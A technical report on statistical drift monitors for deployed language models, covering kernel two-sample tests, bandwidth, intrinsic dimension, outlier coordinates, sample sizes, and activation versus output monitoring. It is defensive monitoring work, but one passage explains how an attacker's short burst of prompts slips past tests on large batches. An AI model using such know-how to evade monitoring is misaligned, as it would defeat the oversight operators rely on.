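Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, found that when the sample size stays fixed and the number of coordinates grows, the energy distance detects only differences in means and total variances. A monitor gets closer to this limit when its operator switches to a model with wider layers but keeps the same batch size. A designer who cannot collect more data can use a different distance instead.

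Their remedy is a new distance between points that makes the test sensitive to differences in the distributions of single coordinates or small groups of coordinates (low-dimensional marginals). The ordinary Euclidean distance applies a nonlinear function to the sum of squared differences over all coordinates, and that sum is nearly constant across pairs of points. The new distance applies the nonlinear function within each small group before adding, which preserves information about the shape of each group's distribution. The computation the test requires grows only linearly with the number of coordinates.

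This test would detect the change from Gaussian to Poisson coordinates and the example in which half the variances rise and half fall. A Laplace kernel based on the sum of absolute differences should have a similar advantage, because its MMD is approximately a sum of one-coordinate energy distances when the kernel is nearly linear.

Neither method helps if every marginal stays the same and only the dependence between groups changes. The result also depends on the coordinate axes, so rotating the activations can change what the test detects. Rotation does not affect a kernel based on Euclidean distance.

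### Data near a low-dimensional surface

The moment-detection rates assume that the data vary in a number of directions comparable to d. If the data instead lie on a low-dimensional curved surface, many pairs of points are close together, and a narrow kernel can compare the two distributions region by region.

Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, analysed this case. Let s be the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions along the surface, and let Δ be the squared difference between the two probability densities, integrated over the surface. For a small bandwidth γ, the squared MMD is approximately proportional to γ^s·Δ, because only points within a distance of about γ count as similar, and their share is proportional to γ^s. The paper bounds the random error by a multiple of √(γ^s/n), where n here is the total number of points.

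The bandwidth has to be large enough for each point to have neighbours but small enough not to blur the difference between the densities. Balancing these requirements gives a bandwidth proportional to n^(−1/(s+4β)) and a smallest detectable difference of

Δ ∝ n^(−2β/(s+4β)),

where β, which is at most 2, measures how smooth the densities are. The ambient dimension d does not appear. Kim, Lee and Lei (2018), in *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression*, reached a similar conclusion for tests that use nearest-neighbour or kernel regression to find where two distributions differ. The performance of those tests also depends only on the intrinsic dimension.

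Intrinsic dimension still costs samples. With s = 10 and β = 2, Δ falls as n^(−2/9), so detecting a Δ half as large takes about 23 times as many points. Cheng and Xie suspect that their rate is not the best possible for the full statistic. In flat space, earlier work had already proved a faster rate, in which the exponent is twice as large, and they conjecture that it also holds on surfaces. The table gives the factor by which the sample must grow to halve the smallest detectable Δ, again with β = 2:

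| Intrinsic dimension | Proved rate | Conjectured rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 23 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 134 million | about 12,000 |

The bandwidth should shrink slowly as data accumulate. At s = 10, it should be about 12% smaller with ten times as much data.

One experiment tested the prediction about ambient dimension by rotating an image of a handwritten "8" by angles between 0 and 90 degrees. The rotated images form a curve, so the intrinsic dimension is 1 at any resolution. The two samples had different distributions of angles, and the image size ranged from 10×10 to 40×40 pixels (100 to 1,600 coordinates). Power did not fall as the images grew. The best bandwidth was about 20 grey levels per pixel, whereas the median heuristic gave about 70.

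A second experiment used about 6,000 handwritten digits per sample. In one sample, 2.5% of the images came from a group of similar-looking 1s. A bandwidth of 25 grey levels per pixel separated the statistic from its no-change distribution more clearly than one set to the median, 93. The experiment compared only one pair of samples, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure power. The digits form several clusters rather than one smooth surface, so the result suggests that narrow kernels can help even when the theorem's assumptions don't strictly hold.

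### How noise limits the bandwidth

Real data at best lie near a surface, not exactly on it. Cheng and Xie show that their result still holds with Gaussian noise in every ambient coordinate if the noise's standard deviation σ is below about γ/√d. With 4,096 coordinates, this limit is about 1/64 of the bandwidth. The noise moves a point by about σ√d in total, so the condition keeps the total displacement below about one bandwidth.

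The noise condition, which is equivalent to requiring γ to be at least about σ√d, reconciles their small bandwidths with the large ones that suit mean shifts. In the spherical Gaussian model used for mean shifts, the data are all noise, and the typical distance between points is also of order σ√d. The smallest bandwidth that meets the condition is therefore about as large as the median distance. When points are spread widely along a surface with little noise around it, the median distance is much larger than σ√d, so a bandwidth well below the median can still meet the condition.

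The number of close pairs shows the same contrast. On a 10-dimensional surface, roughly one pair in a thousand lies within half the typical distance, so two samples of 1,500 still give a narrow kernel several thousand close pairs. In 4,096 independent coordinates, effectively no pairs are that close.

The condition on σ is probably stricter than necessary. Noise adds almost the same amount to every squared distance, and that shared amount does not affect a permutation test. Only the variation around it weakens the test, and its standard deviation in the kernel's exponent is σ²√(2d)/γ². When Cheng and Xie added noise of 20 grey levels to the rotated digits, bandwidths of 10 or more per pixel performed about as well as before, but a bandwidth of 5 did worse than the median bandwidth. The loss was greatest for the smallest images, which fits the calculated standard deviations at that bandwidth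 of 2.3 for the 10×10 images and 0.6 for the 40×40 ones.

### Which assumptions activations meet

Yan and Zhang assume that every point is a linear mixture of independent variables and that no direction's variance grows with the dimension d. If a few directions hold most of the variance, distances vary more than the number of coordinates suggests. For Gaussian data, the ratio of the squared distance's standard deviation to its mean is √(2/r), where r = (Tr Σ)²/Tr(Σ²) is an effective number of directions. This ratio is 2.2% when r = 4,096 but 20% when r = 50. A kernel curves much more over the wider range, so the test can detect changes other than those in the mean and total variance. A reference sample is enough to estimate r before choosing a kernel.

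The surface theory uses the intrinsic dimension, which researchers usually estimate from distances to near neighbours. As the dimension rises, the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours tend to become more similar. The TwoNN estimator uses the ratio of these two distances to estimate the dimension.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) describes activations as lying on surfaces whose dimension is orders of magnitude below the number of coordinates. The estimated dimension peaked in the intermediate layers, but the peak was much smaller for random text and absent in untrained models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the estimate started at a moderate value and peaked in the middle layers in all six models it examined. If these estimates are right, a local comparison may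 need the most samples in the middle layers, which often represent content best.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) argues that the common estimators do not measure the true intrinsic dimension. They greatly underestimate it when it is high. Their estimates also rose across the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, which conflicts with a theorem in the paper. The theorem states that a mapping that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor cannot increase the dimension, and most network layers are mappings of this kind.

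The theorem is less decisive for the last token's activation than for a layer's whole output. At each layer, the last token also takes in information from earlier tokens, so its dimension could rise even if the whole output's does not. The downward bias is the more serious problem for a monitor, because an estimate that is too low leads to a sample size that is too small.

The estimate also depends on how many neighbours it uses and on the final words of the texts. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) examines last-token activations from Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates per layer. Each dataset held 10,000 passages ending in a noun, and the number of different nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000 across datasets. In early and middle layers, activations for the same final word formed tight clusters. An estimate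 that used fewer neighbours than there were passages per noun measured the variation within one word's cluster, while one that used more neighbours measured how the clusters were arranged.

The mix of words in a sample can reverse a comparison of intrinsic dimension. In ordinary text, nouns appeared to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions. After Osman and colleagues matched the two groups for the number of different words and the number of passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

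A monitor that keeps the last token's activation may therefore sample from many clusters, one for each final word, rather than from the single connected surface that Cheng and Xie assume. If users start ending their prompts with different words, the cluster weights change, and the test may raise an alarm even if the topics stay the same. In a chat system that appends the same marker to every prompt, all the activations may belong to a single cluster.

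Text embeddings seem to have a low intrinsic dimension but vary in many directions. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 8 for embeddings with 384 coordinates, but needed 160 principal directions to capture 90% of their variance. We would expect both results from a low-dimensional surface that curves through many directions. The rates for an intrinsic dimension of 10 are therefore a plausible starting point for embeddings, although the true dimension may be higher.

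### Drift that leaves the mean in place

*Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* (Yang, 2026) compared detectors on changes designed to preserve the mean of the embeddings. In one scenario, "geometric reorganization", the mean stayed exactly fixed. The experiments tested eight topological features and six conventional detectors on two datasets, using two embedding models and five random seeds.

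Persistent homology describes the shape of a set of points by linking points at gradually increasing distances. Its simplest summary, the H₀ diagram, records the distances at which separate groups of points merge. A Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one diagram must move to match those in another.

For the reorganised embeddings, this topological statistic had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for MMD with a Gaussian kernel, the best conventional method. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a window with drift higher than one without, so 0.5 is chance. Conventional methods did better when the mix of subtopics changed, and every method had only moderate power against changes in style.

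MMD scores well above chance, so a kernel test can still detect a change in embeddings when the mean stays fixed. The topological statistic may do better because groups merge through their closest points, which makes it sensitive to short distances. If so, a narrower kernel or another local statistic might close some of the gap. Kaleche offers some support for this with an artificial example, a circle and a filled disc with the same covariance. Persistent homology separated them perfectly, but so did a simple nearest-neighbour density estimate.

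### Matching the kernel to the size of the change

Kaleche proposes a "scale law" that links the size of a change to the moments needed to detect it. Suppose that a feature of size ε, measured relative to the whole dataset, contains a fraction f of the points. A test based on a polynomial then needs a degree of at least

log(1/f)/(2ε).

To detect a feature that contains 5% of the points and has size 0.1, a polynomial test must have degree at least 15. The bound doesn't cover Gaussian kernels, which aren't polynomials, but a wide Gaussian kernel in high dimension behaves much like a low-degree polynomial. This suggests that it will also detect small features poorly.

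The proposed solution is to make the kernel about as wide as the change. The argument for this width is partly numerical, so the experiments matter more than the theory. Kaleche replaced a small fraction of the embeddings in windows of 200 with a compact blob of known radius, tried 24 bandwidths, and recorded which gave the highest AUC. Across 26 runs with two embedding models and two text collections, the median ratio of the best bandwidth to the blob's radius was 1.12, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 1.01 and 1.52.

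The full range was much wider, from 0.65 to 4.07, because the AUC often had two peaks. In the most variable case, one peak was near the blob's radius and the other was almost exactly at the median distance between points, and the two had nearly the same AUC. There are probably two peaks because the blob creates a dense region, which a narrow kernel detects, and moves the overall mean slightly, which a wide kernel detects.

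In embeddings reduced to nine coordinates, the best bandwidth still followed the blob's radius when that radius was only 0.28 times the typical distance between nearest neighbours. A test can work at this scale because it pools information from all pairs of points, so it does not have to resolve the blob around any single point.

To apply the rule, the designer has to know the size of the change in advance. Kaleche estimated it from windows with and without the blob, and the results were 1.6 to 3.0 times too large. In a real monitor, there are no confirmed examples of a change that has never occurred. If the designer has examples of the changes that matter, they can measure the size and set the bandwidth to match. Otherwise it is safer to use several bandwidths, from the median distance down to a small fraction of it, in a test that accounts for using more than one.

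## Working out how many samples are needed

We can solve the power formula for n and use it to plan a monitor. The designer works in four steps:

1. State the smallest mean shift δ worth catching.
2. Estimate from reference data how much the activations vary.
3. Solve for n, the number of prompts in each sample.
4. Plant shifts of that size in real activations and count how often the test raises an alarm.

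The answer is a number of independent prompts, so ten prompts from one conversation count for fewer than ten.

### One case worked through

Suppose the designer wants a level of 0.05 and a power of 0.8 against a shift with Ψ² = 0.1, which is about a third of a standard deviation long. To begin with, let the coordinates be uncorrelated and have equal variance. The weak-signal formula then gives

n ≈ √(8d) · (z_α + z_β)/Ψ².

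Here z_β is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1 − power. For a power of 0.8, z_β is 0.842, so with z_α = 1.645, z_α + z_β is 2.487. If the designer knows the direction of the shift, the required sample size is instead 2(z_α + z_β)²/Ψ².

| Case | n, weak-signal formula | n, full formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction known, any d | – | 124 |
| d = 64 | 563 | 642 |
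| d = 1,024 | 2,250 | 2,333 |
| d = 4,096 | 4,501 | 4,584 |

So a monitor with 4,096 coordinates needs about 4,600 prompts per sample, 37 times as many as a test along a known shift direction. The weak-signal formula underestimates the number of prompts by about 80 in each row, which matters only when d is small.

For a given d, level and power, the product nΨ² is fixed (about 458 in the last row), so detecting a shift half as long takes four times as many prompts. Stricter error rates increase the number much less. For example, a level of 0.01 and a power of 0.9 would raise it from 4,600 to about 6,700.

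The two samples don't have to be the same size. *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing* (Chen and Qin, 2010) gives a power formula for unequal samples. When the covariances are equal, this means replacing n with 2n₁n₂/(n₁+n₂). A reference sample of 25,200 would let the monitored sample shrink from 4,600 to about 2,520, but the monitored sample can't go below about 2,300 however large the reference sample is. The paper's separate formula for strong shifts swaps two variances, an error that Ramdas and colleagues confirmed with Chen and Qin. It is therefore safer to use the full formula throughout.

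### When only some of the traffic changes

Often only a small share ε of the prompts is unusual. If the mean activation of those prompts lies a distance D from the normal mean, the overall mean moves by only εD, so the required sample size n grows as 1/ε².

In 4,096 coordinates, a typical normal prompt is about 64σ from the normal mean, so a group 20σ away is less extreme than it sounds.

| Share of unusual prompts | Shift in the overall mean | n per sample | Unusual prompts in the monitored sample |
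| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1σ | 460 | 23 |
| 2% | 0.4σ | 2,900 | 57 |
| 1% | 0.2σ | 11,500 | 115 |
| 0.1% | 0.02σ | 1.1 million | 1,100 |

These figures are slightly too low because the number of unusual prompts varies from batch to batch. Allowing for that raises 460 to roughly 540 and 11,500 to about 11,900.

The same calculation can also give the smallest detectable share of traffic for a fixed sample size. A monitor limited to 1,500 prompts per sample can detect this group with 80% power only if the group makes up at least about 2.8% of traffic.

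A larger batch can reduce power. Suppose an attacker sends only 100 such prompts, all within one batch. A batch of n prompts then has ε = 100/n, so nΨ² is 4,000,000/n, which falls as n grows. Power drops below 80% once the batch exceeds about 8,700 prompts. A designer who expects short bursts should therefore test short windows as well as long ones.

If we have examples of the unusual group, we need far fewer prompts, because we can estimate the direction from the mean of normal traffic to the mean of the group. Along that direction, a prompt from the group lies about 20 standard deviations from normal traffic, so scoring each prompt separately would flag it. If the group makes up 1% of traffic, a batch of about 160 prompts has an 80% chance of containing at least one prompt from the group. The batch test needs 11,500 prompts when the direction is unknown.

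### Estimating the noise

Real coordinates have unequal variances and are correlated. The weak-signal formula becomes

n ≈ √(8·Tr(Σ²)) · (z_α + z_β)/‖δ‖².

The designer needs only the single number Tr(Σ²), not the 8.4 million distinct entries of the covariance matrix Σ.

The obvious estimate, the sum of the squared entries of the sample covariance matrix, is too high because squaring turns the random error in each entry into a positive contribution. With 1,500 reference points and 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, it averages about 15,300, when the true value is 4,096. A designer who used it would plan for about 8,700 prompts per sample, nearly twice as many as necessary.

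Aoshima and Yata (2016), in *Two-sample tests for high-dimension, strongly spiked eigenvalue models*, give an unbiased estimator of tr(Σ²), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. It is equivalent to taking four different reference points a, b, c and e, squaring the dot product (a − b)·(c − e), dividing by 4, and averaging over many such sets of four. Splitting 1,500 prompts into sets with no points in common gives 375 sets, and even these are enough to estimate the required sample size n to within about 4% (one standard error) if no coordinate dominates.

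The formula seems to hold when variances are moderately uneven. In one simulation by Ramdas and colleagues, the variances ranged over many orders of magnitude with no single direction dominating, and the mean-difference test, MMD and the energy distance still had the same power.

### What one outlier coordinate does

Now suppose that 4,095 coordinates have variance 1 and one has variance 900. The outlier accounts for 18% of the total variance but 99.5% of Tr(Σ²), because each variance is squared in that sum. √Tr(Σ²) rises from 64 to 902. If the shift is in the other coordinates, n rises about 14-fold, from 4,500 to 63,000.

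This covariance does not meet the conditions of the theorem behind the formula. When one variance is large and the rest are about 1, Chen and Qin's condition requires the large one to be small compared with √d, which is 64 here. Aoshima and Yata prove that when one direction dominates in both samples, the mean-difference statistic follows a shifted and rescaled chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, not a normal distribution. A threshold based on the normal distribution would give a false-alarm rate of about 6.8% instead of 5%. With the correct threshold, n is about 68,000, so the formula still gives the right order of magnitude.

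### Outlier coordinates in language models

Every transformer examined in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) had a handful of coordinates 10 to 100 times larger than the median. These coordinates add noise to a shift test only through their variance across prompts, because a constant value, however large, cancels when the test subtracts one activation from another.

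Many of the largest values are what researchers call massive activations. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), these are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, appear at a single token position and barely change between inputs. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them from outlier features, which belong to a whole coordinate rather than to one token.

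Averaging activations over tokens can make a constant value vary between prompts. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the first token of every prompt has a value that large in one coordinate, it adds 80 to the average for a 100-token prompt but only 40 for a 200-token prompt. That coordinate then mostly reflects prompt length, and its variance dominates that of the others. Leaving the affected token out of the average should fix this, and a monitor that keeps only the last token usually avoids it.

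Some outlier coordinates do vary from token to token. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) computed distances between random tokens in four older models with 768 coordinates, then recomputed them without the highest-variance coordinates. In the ninth of GPT-2's twelve layers, distances without the top three coordinates explained only 0.2% of the variation in the full distances. BERT was much less affected, with 43% explained in its eleventh layer and 99% in its twelfth.

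These coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, and removing them from GPT-2 hardly changed its predictions. A test dominated by them might therefore report a shift because more prompts end in a full stop, but miss a change of topic.

More recent models differ widely in how concentrated their variance is. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, one or two principal directions held 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations. Llama-3-8B, whose largest values reached only 30 to 40, needed hundreds of directions. If a single coordinate held half of the variance and the other 4,095 shared the rest equally, n would rise 64-fold, so the 14-fold example is not the worst case. Some of this variance may come from words at the start of a text, which a last-token monitor would not record.

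A designer also can't assume that the next model will have the same outliers. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), outliers formed again in models with 160 and 290 million parameters, even after the researchers gave each model a protected channel meant to make them unnecessary. But *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a model with 1.4 billion parameters that Park and colleagues trained without the usual outliers by changing the optimiser. Computing each coordinate's variance on the reference sample shows which outliers, if any, are present in the model and layer in use.

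### Standardising, clipping and whitening

Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the example with one outlier, it restores the original sample size for shifts in the other coordinates, but it makes shifts in the outlier itself harder to detect. The table compares it with two alternatives:

| Treatment | n for a shift with ‖δ‖² = 0.1 outside the outlier | n for a shift of one standard deviation in the outlier |
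| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68,000 | 16 |
| Standardise every coordinate | 4,600 | 460 |
| Drop the outlier | 4,600 | never detected |
| Test the outlier separately, with each test at level 0.025 | 5,200 | 19 |

Separate testing looks like the best choice here because it needs only 13% more prompts in one case and almost no extra in the other. Engineers who compress models take a similar approach. According to *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), LLM.int8() stores outlier coordinates at higher precision than the rest, while SmoothQuant rescales the activations.

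**Clipping** replaces any value beyond a cap with the cap, which suits a coordinate that is usually ordinary but occasionally huge. Suppose a coordinate has variance 1 for most prompts but equals 300 for one prompt in a hundred. Its overall variance is then about 900, and standardising would shrink its ordinary variation by a factor of 30. Clipping at ±5 instead reduces the variance to about 1.2 without changing the ordinary values. The median absolute deviation is a better basis for the cap than the standard deviation, because extreme values barely affect it. Clipping is less useful for a coordinate that varies widely on every prompt, since most of its values would be clipped.

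**Whitening** rescales every principal direction to the same variance, which also removes correlations. It requires inverting the covariance matrix, and the sample covariance matrix has no inverse when there are fewer points than coordinates. Even with more points than coordinates, the variance estimates can still be inaccurate. With 8,192 points in 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, the estimated variances along the principal directions range from about 0.09 to 2.9, so whitening would stretch some directions and shrink others only because of estimation error.

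Whitening can make a test worse even when the true covariance is known. Aoshima and Yata simulated data with 16 to 1,024 correlated coordinates whose variances rose from about 0.5 to 1.5, and shifted ten coordinates by 1. Whitening with the true covariance beat the plain test when the shifted coordinates had the smallest variances, but did far worse when they had the largest. Standardising with the true variances also beat the plain test in only one of the two cases, and did worse in the other. The standardised test raised far too many false alarms when it estimated the variances from its own samples of at most 32 points.

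That last problem should be much smaller for a monitor with thousands of reference prompts, and a permutation test avoids it if the scaling comes from separate reference data. Neither removes the dependence on direction. Aoshima and Yata recommend the plain test unless one variance dominates, in which case they recommend removing the dominant directions. Standardising every coordinate is therefore worthwhile mainly when the variances differ by much more than the factor of three in their simulation.

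Experiments on language models favour standardising, but they do not show that it makes shifts easier to detect. Timkey and van Schijndel compared word similarities from each model with human judgements. Standardising improved the match most overall, although it did not consistently help in BERT's early layers. Converting values to ranks improved the match in every layer of every model, but often by less. Removing the top seven principal directions generally helped too, but not in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) measured how far standardising reorders similarities. For LLaMA2, the rank correlation between similarities before and after was 0.65 on English sentences with neutral contexts but 0.96 on natural ones. For a sentence-embedding model, it was about 0.97 on both. Standardising can therefore change a test on activations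 considerably while hardly affecting one on embeddings.

### Checking power with planted shifts

The formulas leave out skewed distributions, clusters and any mistakes in the code. A simulation with real activations includes all of these:

1. Draw two groups of n prompts at random from a large pool of reference data, with no prompt in both groups.
2. Change the second group, either by adding δ to every activation or by replacing a share ε of the prompts with examples of the unwanted kind.
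3. Run the whole test, including any rescaling and the permutation step.
4. Repeat 400 times. The share of runs that raise an alarm estimates the power, with a standard error of about two percentage points when the power is 80%.

The groups must not overlap, because a prompt that appears in both has a similarity of 1 with itself, which lowers the MMD estimate and hides part of the shift.

Replacing prompts is more realistic than adding a vector because it also changes the shape of the distribution. Adding a vector is useful when the designer has no examples, because they can try several directions. A random direction spreads the shift over thousands of coordinates and puts almost none of it in any outlier coordinate, so the designer should also plant shifts along the directions with the most and the least variance. A single average over random directions would hide the difference between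 these two cases.

Running the test 400 times on samples of 4,600 may take too much compute. For a kernel that is nearly linear over the data, power depends on n and Ψ² only through their product, so the designer can first use samples of 460 and a shift √10 times as long. The formula again predicts 80% power. If the test raises an alarm in only 60% of these runs, samples of 4,600 are probably too small for the original shift.

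The designer should also run the simulation without a planted shift, to check that the test raises alarms about 5% of the time. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) reports simulations in which a threshold from the normal distribution gave slightly too many false alarms with 25 points per sample and 50 coordinates. The error tended to grow as the coordinates became more dependent, while permutation tests stayed accurate. The normal distribution is therefore good enough for planning n, but the monitor should get its threshold from permutations.

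A second control compares batches from two different trusted weeks. If the test raises alarms much more than 5% of the time, ordinary traffic shifts detectably from week to week. More samples would only make those alarms more frequent, so the designer has to widen the reference period to include that variation or choose a representation less sensitive to it.

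## Choosing what to measure: activations, embeddings, text features or outputs

The required sample size depends on how large the shift is relative to the noise, and both depend on what the monitor measures. A change in traffic can move the mean activation a long way, barely alter word counts, and leave the model's answers unchanged. Designers should therefore choose the representation before the kernel.

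### Which changes each representation can detect

Three parts of a deployed system can change: the prompts, the model, and the sampling procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. An embedding or text feature of the prompt depends only on the prompt, so a test on it cannot detect a new model. Activations depend on the prompt and the model's weights, and outputs also depend on the sampling procedure.

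*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes that a provider can make to a hosted model, including fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision), distillation, further reinforcement learning and a new system prompt. A new system prompt doesn't change the weights, but it does change the activations of the user's tokens, because those tokens come after it. A monitor that uses only the user's text would not detect this change.

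Activations recorded while the model reads a prompt cannot reveal a sampling fault, because sampling has not started yet. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes such a fault at Anthropic, where a bug kept the most likely tokens from appearing and went unnoticed for weeks. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, which a test on the answers could have detected.

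After an alarm on activations, the operator can hold either the prompts or the model fixed to find out which one changed. If the current model gives different activations on the reference prompts than those originally recorded, the model or its setup has changed. If the old model gives different activations on recent prompts than on the reference prompts, the prompts have changed.

### Processing text cannot add information about a shift

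Suppose a fixed model computes a representation h(x) from a text x. Anyone who has the text can compute h(x), so every alarm rule based on h(x) is also a rule based on x. For a given level and sample size, the best possible test on the text is therefore at least as powerful as the best possible test on the activations. This is one form of the data-processing inequality. For the KL divergence, it reads

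KL(P_h ‖ Q_h) ≤ KL(P ‖ Q),

where P and Q are the distributions of the text before and after the shift, and P_h and Q_h are the corresponding distributions of h(x).

For example, suppose coding prompts fall from 50% of traffic to 30%, medical prompts rise from 30% to 50%, and the other 20% stay the same. The KL divergence between the old and new traffic is 0.10. A binary feature that counts both coding and medical prompts as technical equals 1 for 80% of prompts before and after the change, so its KL divergence is zero and no test on it can detect the change. A feature with a different value for each of the three kinds of prompt would keep the full divergence of 0.10.

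Language models seem to resemble the second feature. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different inputs almost always lead to different activations, and reports no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. The theorem covers the last token's activation in the final layer and assumes the weights have unlimited precision. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the model's full distribution over next tokens. A single sampled answer carries much less information than that distribution, and averaging activations over tokens can also lose information.

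If activations and text hold the same information, activations can only help by representing it in a form that the test can use more easily. The inequality compares the best possible tests, which require knowing P and Q, and a kernel test is usually far from the best. A change of topic is spread across thousands of words in the text, but it may move the activations in one consistent direction, which a Gaussian kernel detects well.

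The same arrangement can also hurt, because activations mix the change with everything else that varies between prompts. Suppose medical prompts rise from 5% to 8% of traffic, and their mean activation lies 20 standard deviations (of one coordinate) from the mean of the other prompts, in 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates. The table shows how many prompts per sample a test needs for 80% power at α = 0.05:

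| Representation | Prompts per sample |
| --- | --- |
| Yes/no feature "is this medical?", with no errors | 830 |
| Activations, direction unknown | 1,900 |
| The same feature, but it misses 20% of medical prompts and wrongly flags 5% of the others | 2,200 |

A good text feature performs best here because its designer already knew what to count, which is equivalent to knowing the direction of the shift. It loses this advantage when it is moderately inaccurate, and it has no power against changes its designer did not think of.

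### Why a model update invalidates the reference

The inequality assumes that h stays fixed. After a model update, the same prompts produce different activations, so a test against the old reference can raise an alarm even if the prompts have not shifted. The alarm is correct in that the activations have changed, but the monitor can no longer detect whether the prompts have shifted too. If the new model's activations have a different number of coordinates, the kernel cannot compare the two samples.

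*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that fine-tuning and quantization typically change all of a model's weights, even when the update is small. The paper therefore looks for changes in the log probabilities of a single output token on one short, fixed prompt.

If the operator kept the reference prompts, they can rebuild an activation reference by running those prompts through the new model. Otherwise they have to collect a new reference sample, and the monitor has little power until that sample is large enough.

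Text features such as length or the share of prompts that contain code do not depend on the monitored model, so their reference data stays valid after that model is updated. The same is true of an embedding if the operator keeps a frozen copy of the embedding model. A hosted embedding model, or a hosted language model that answers yes/no questions about each prompt, may change without notice and cause false alarms.

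### Access, cost, privacy and readability

A model's operator can record activations from computation the model already performs. A vector of 4,096 coordinates takes about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per coordinate, so storing one vector for each of 1,500 prompts takes about 12 megabytes. Storing every token's vector for 200-token prompts would take 200 times as much. Customers of a hosted model usually cannot get activations and must use their own prompts, the answers and, on some services, the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.

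Storing activations instead of text does not protect users' privacy. Nikolaou and colleagues present an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs the exact input from activations in time proportional to its length. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same problem using the final layer's activation for every token. Keeping only one vector per prompt gives an attacker less information, but the last token's activation still identifies the prompt in principle. Researchers have also trained models to recover prompts from output distributions, but simple counts reveal much less.

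Text features are the easiest to interpret, because an alarm on prompt length means that prompts have become longer or shorter. Differences between answers are also easy to understand. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a method that compares a model's answers to the same prompts before and after a modification, and searches for differences it can describe in words and confirm statistically. An alarm on activations or embeddings needs further analysis before anyone can say what changed.

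| | Activations on prompts | Embeddings of prompts | Text features of prompts | Outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detects a change in prompts | yes | yes | only in the chosen features | if the answers change |
| Detects a change in the model | yes | no | no | if the answers change |
| Detects a sampling fault | no | no | no | yes |
| Access needed | model internals | prompt text | prompt text | answers only |
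| Extra computation | little | one pass through a second model | little for counts, a model call for judgements | none on live traffic, new queries for an audit |
| Privacy risk of storing them | high | probably high | low for counts | high if answers repeat private text |
| After a model update | needs a new reference | reference survives | reference survives | needs a new reference |
| Readability of an alarm | low | low | high | medium |

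Classifier scores and sparse features computed from activations fall between these columns. The next section covers them as ways to reduce the number of coordinates.

### What Model Equality Testing found about outputs

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) provide the best evidence on outputs in *Model Equality Testing*. They asked whether a customer can tell from answers alone that a hosted model differs from the published one. They compared full-precision models with quantized versions and with watermarked ones, whose word choices carry a hidden statistical signature. Each test used 25 Wikipedia passages as prompts and a significance level of 0.05. Each sample contained 250 completions of up to 50 tokens, an average of ten per prompt. They repeated the experiment on five models and ten sets of prompts.

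The "Hamming" kernel equals zero for completions of different prompts. For two completions of the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same token. The test using this kernel had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations.

The longer version of the paper, *Model Equality Testing* (2024), reports the power of other kernels at the same sample size. For Llama-3 8B, the results were:

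| Kernel | Similarity of two completions | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hamming | number of positions with matching tokens | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Levenshtein | exp(−number of edits that turn one into the other) | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| One-hot | 1 if identical, otherwise 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

All three kernels use the same text, so their results differ only because they measure similarity differently. With unlimited data, the one-hot kernel detects every change. But two random 50-token completions are almost never identical, so with 250 completions per sample it finds almost no matches.

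The Levenshtein kernel probably fails for a similar reason. Two completions 30 edits apart have a similarity of about 10⁻¹³, so the kernel behaves like a Gaussian kernel with far too small a bandwidth. Dividing the number of edits by a typical distance before taking the exponential might help considerably.

The Hamming kernel gains power by discarding information. It depends only on how often each token appears at each position and ignores dependence between positions. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, while another picks each word independently. Both produce "yes" half the time at each position, so a test using this kernel cannot distinguish them. The lost information may also matter in practice. When Gao and colleagues compared 32-bit with 16-bit weights, the Hamming kernel's power rose only slowly with sample size, while other tests reached full power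 with enough samples.

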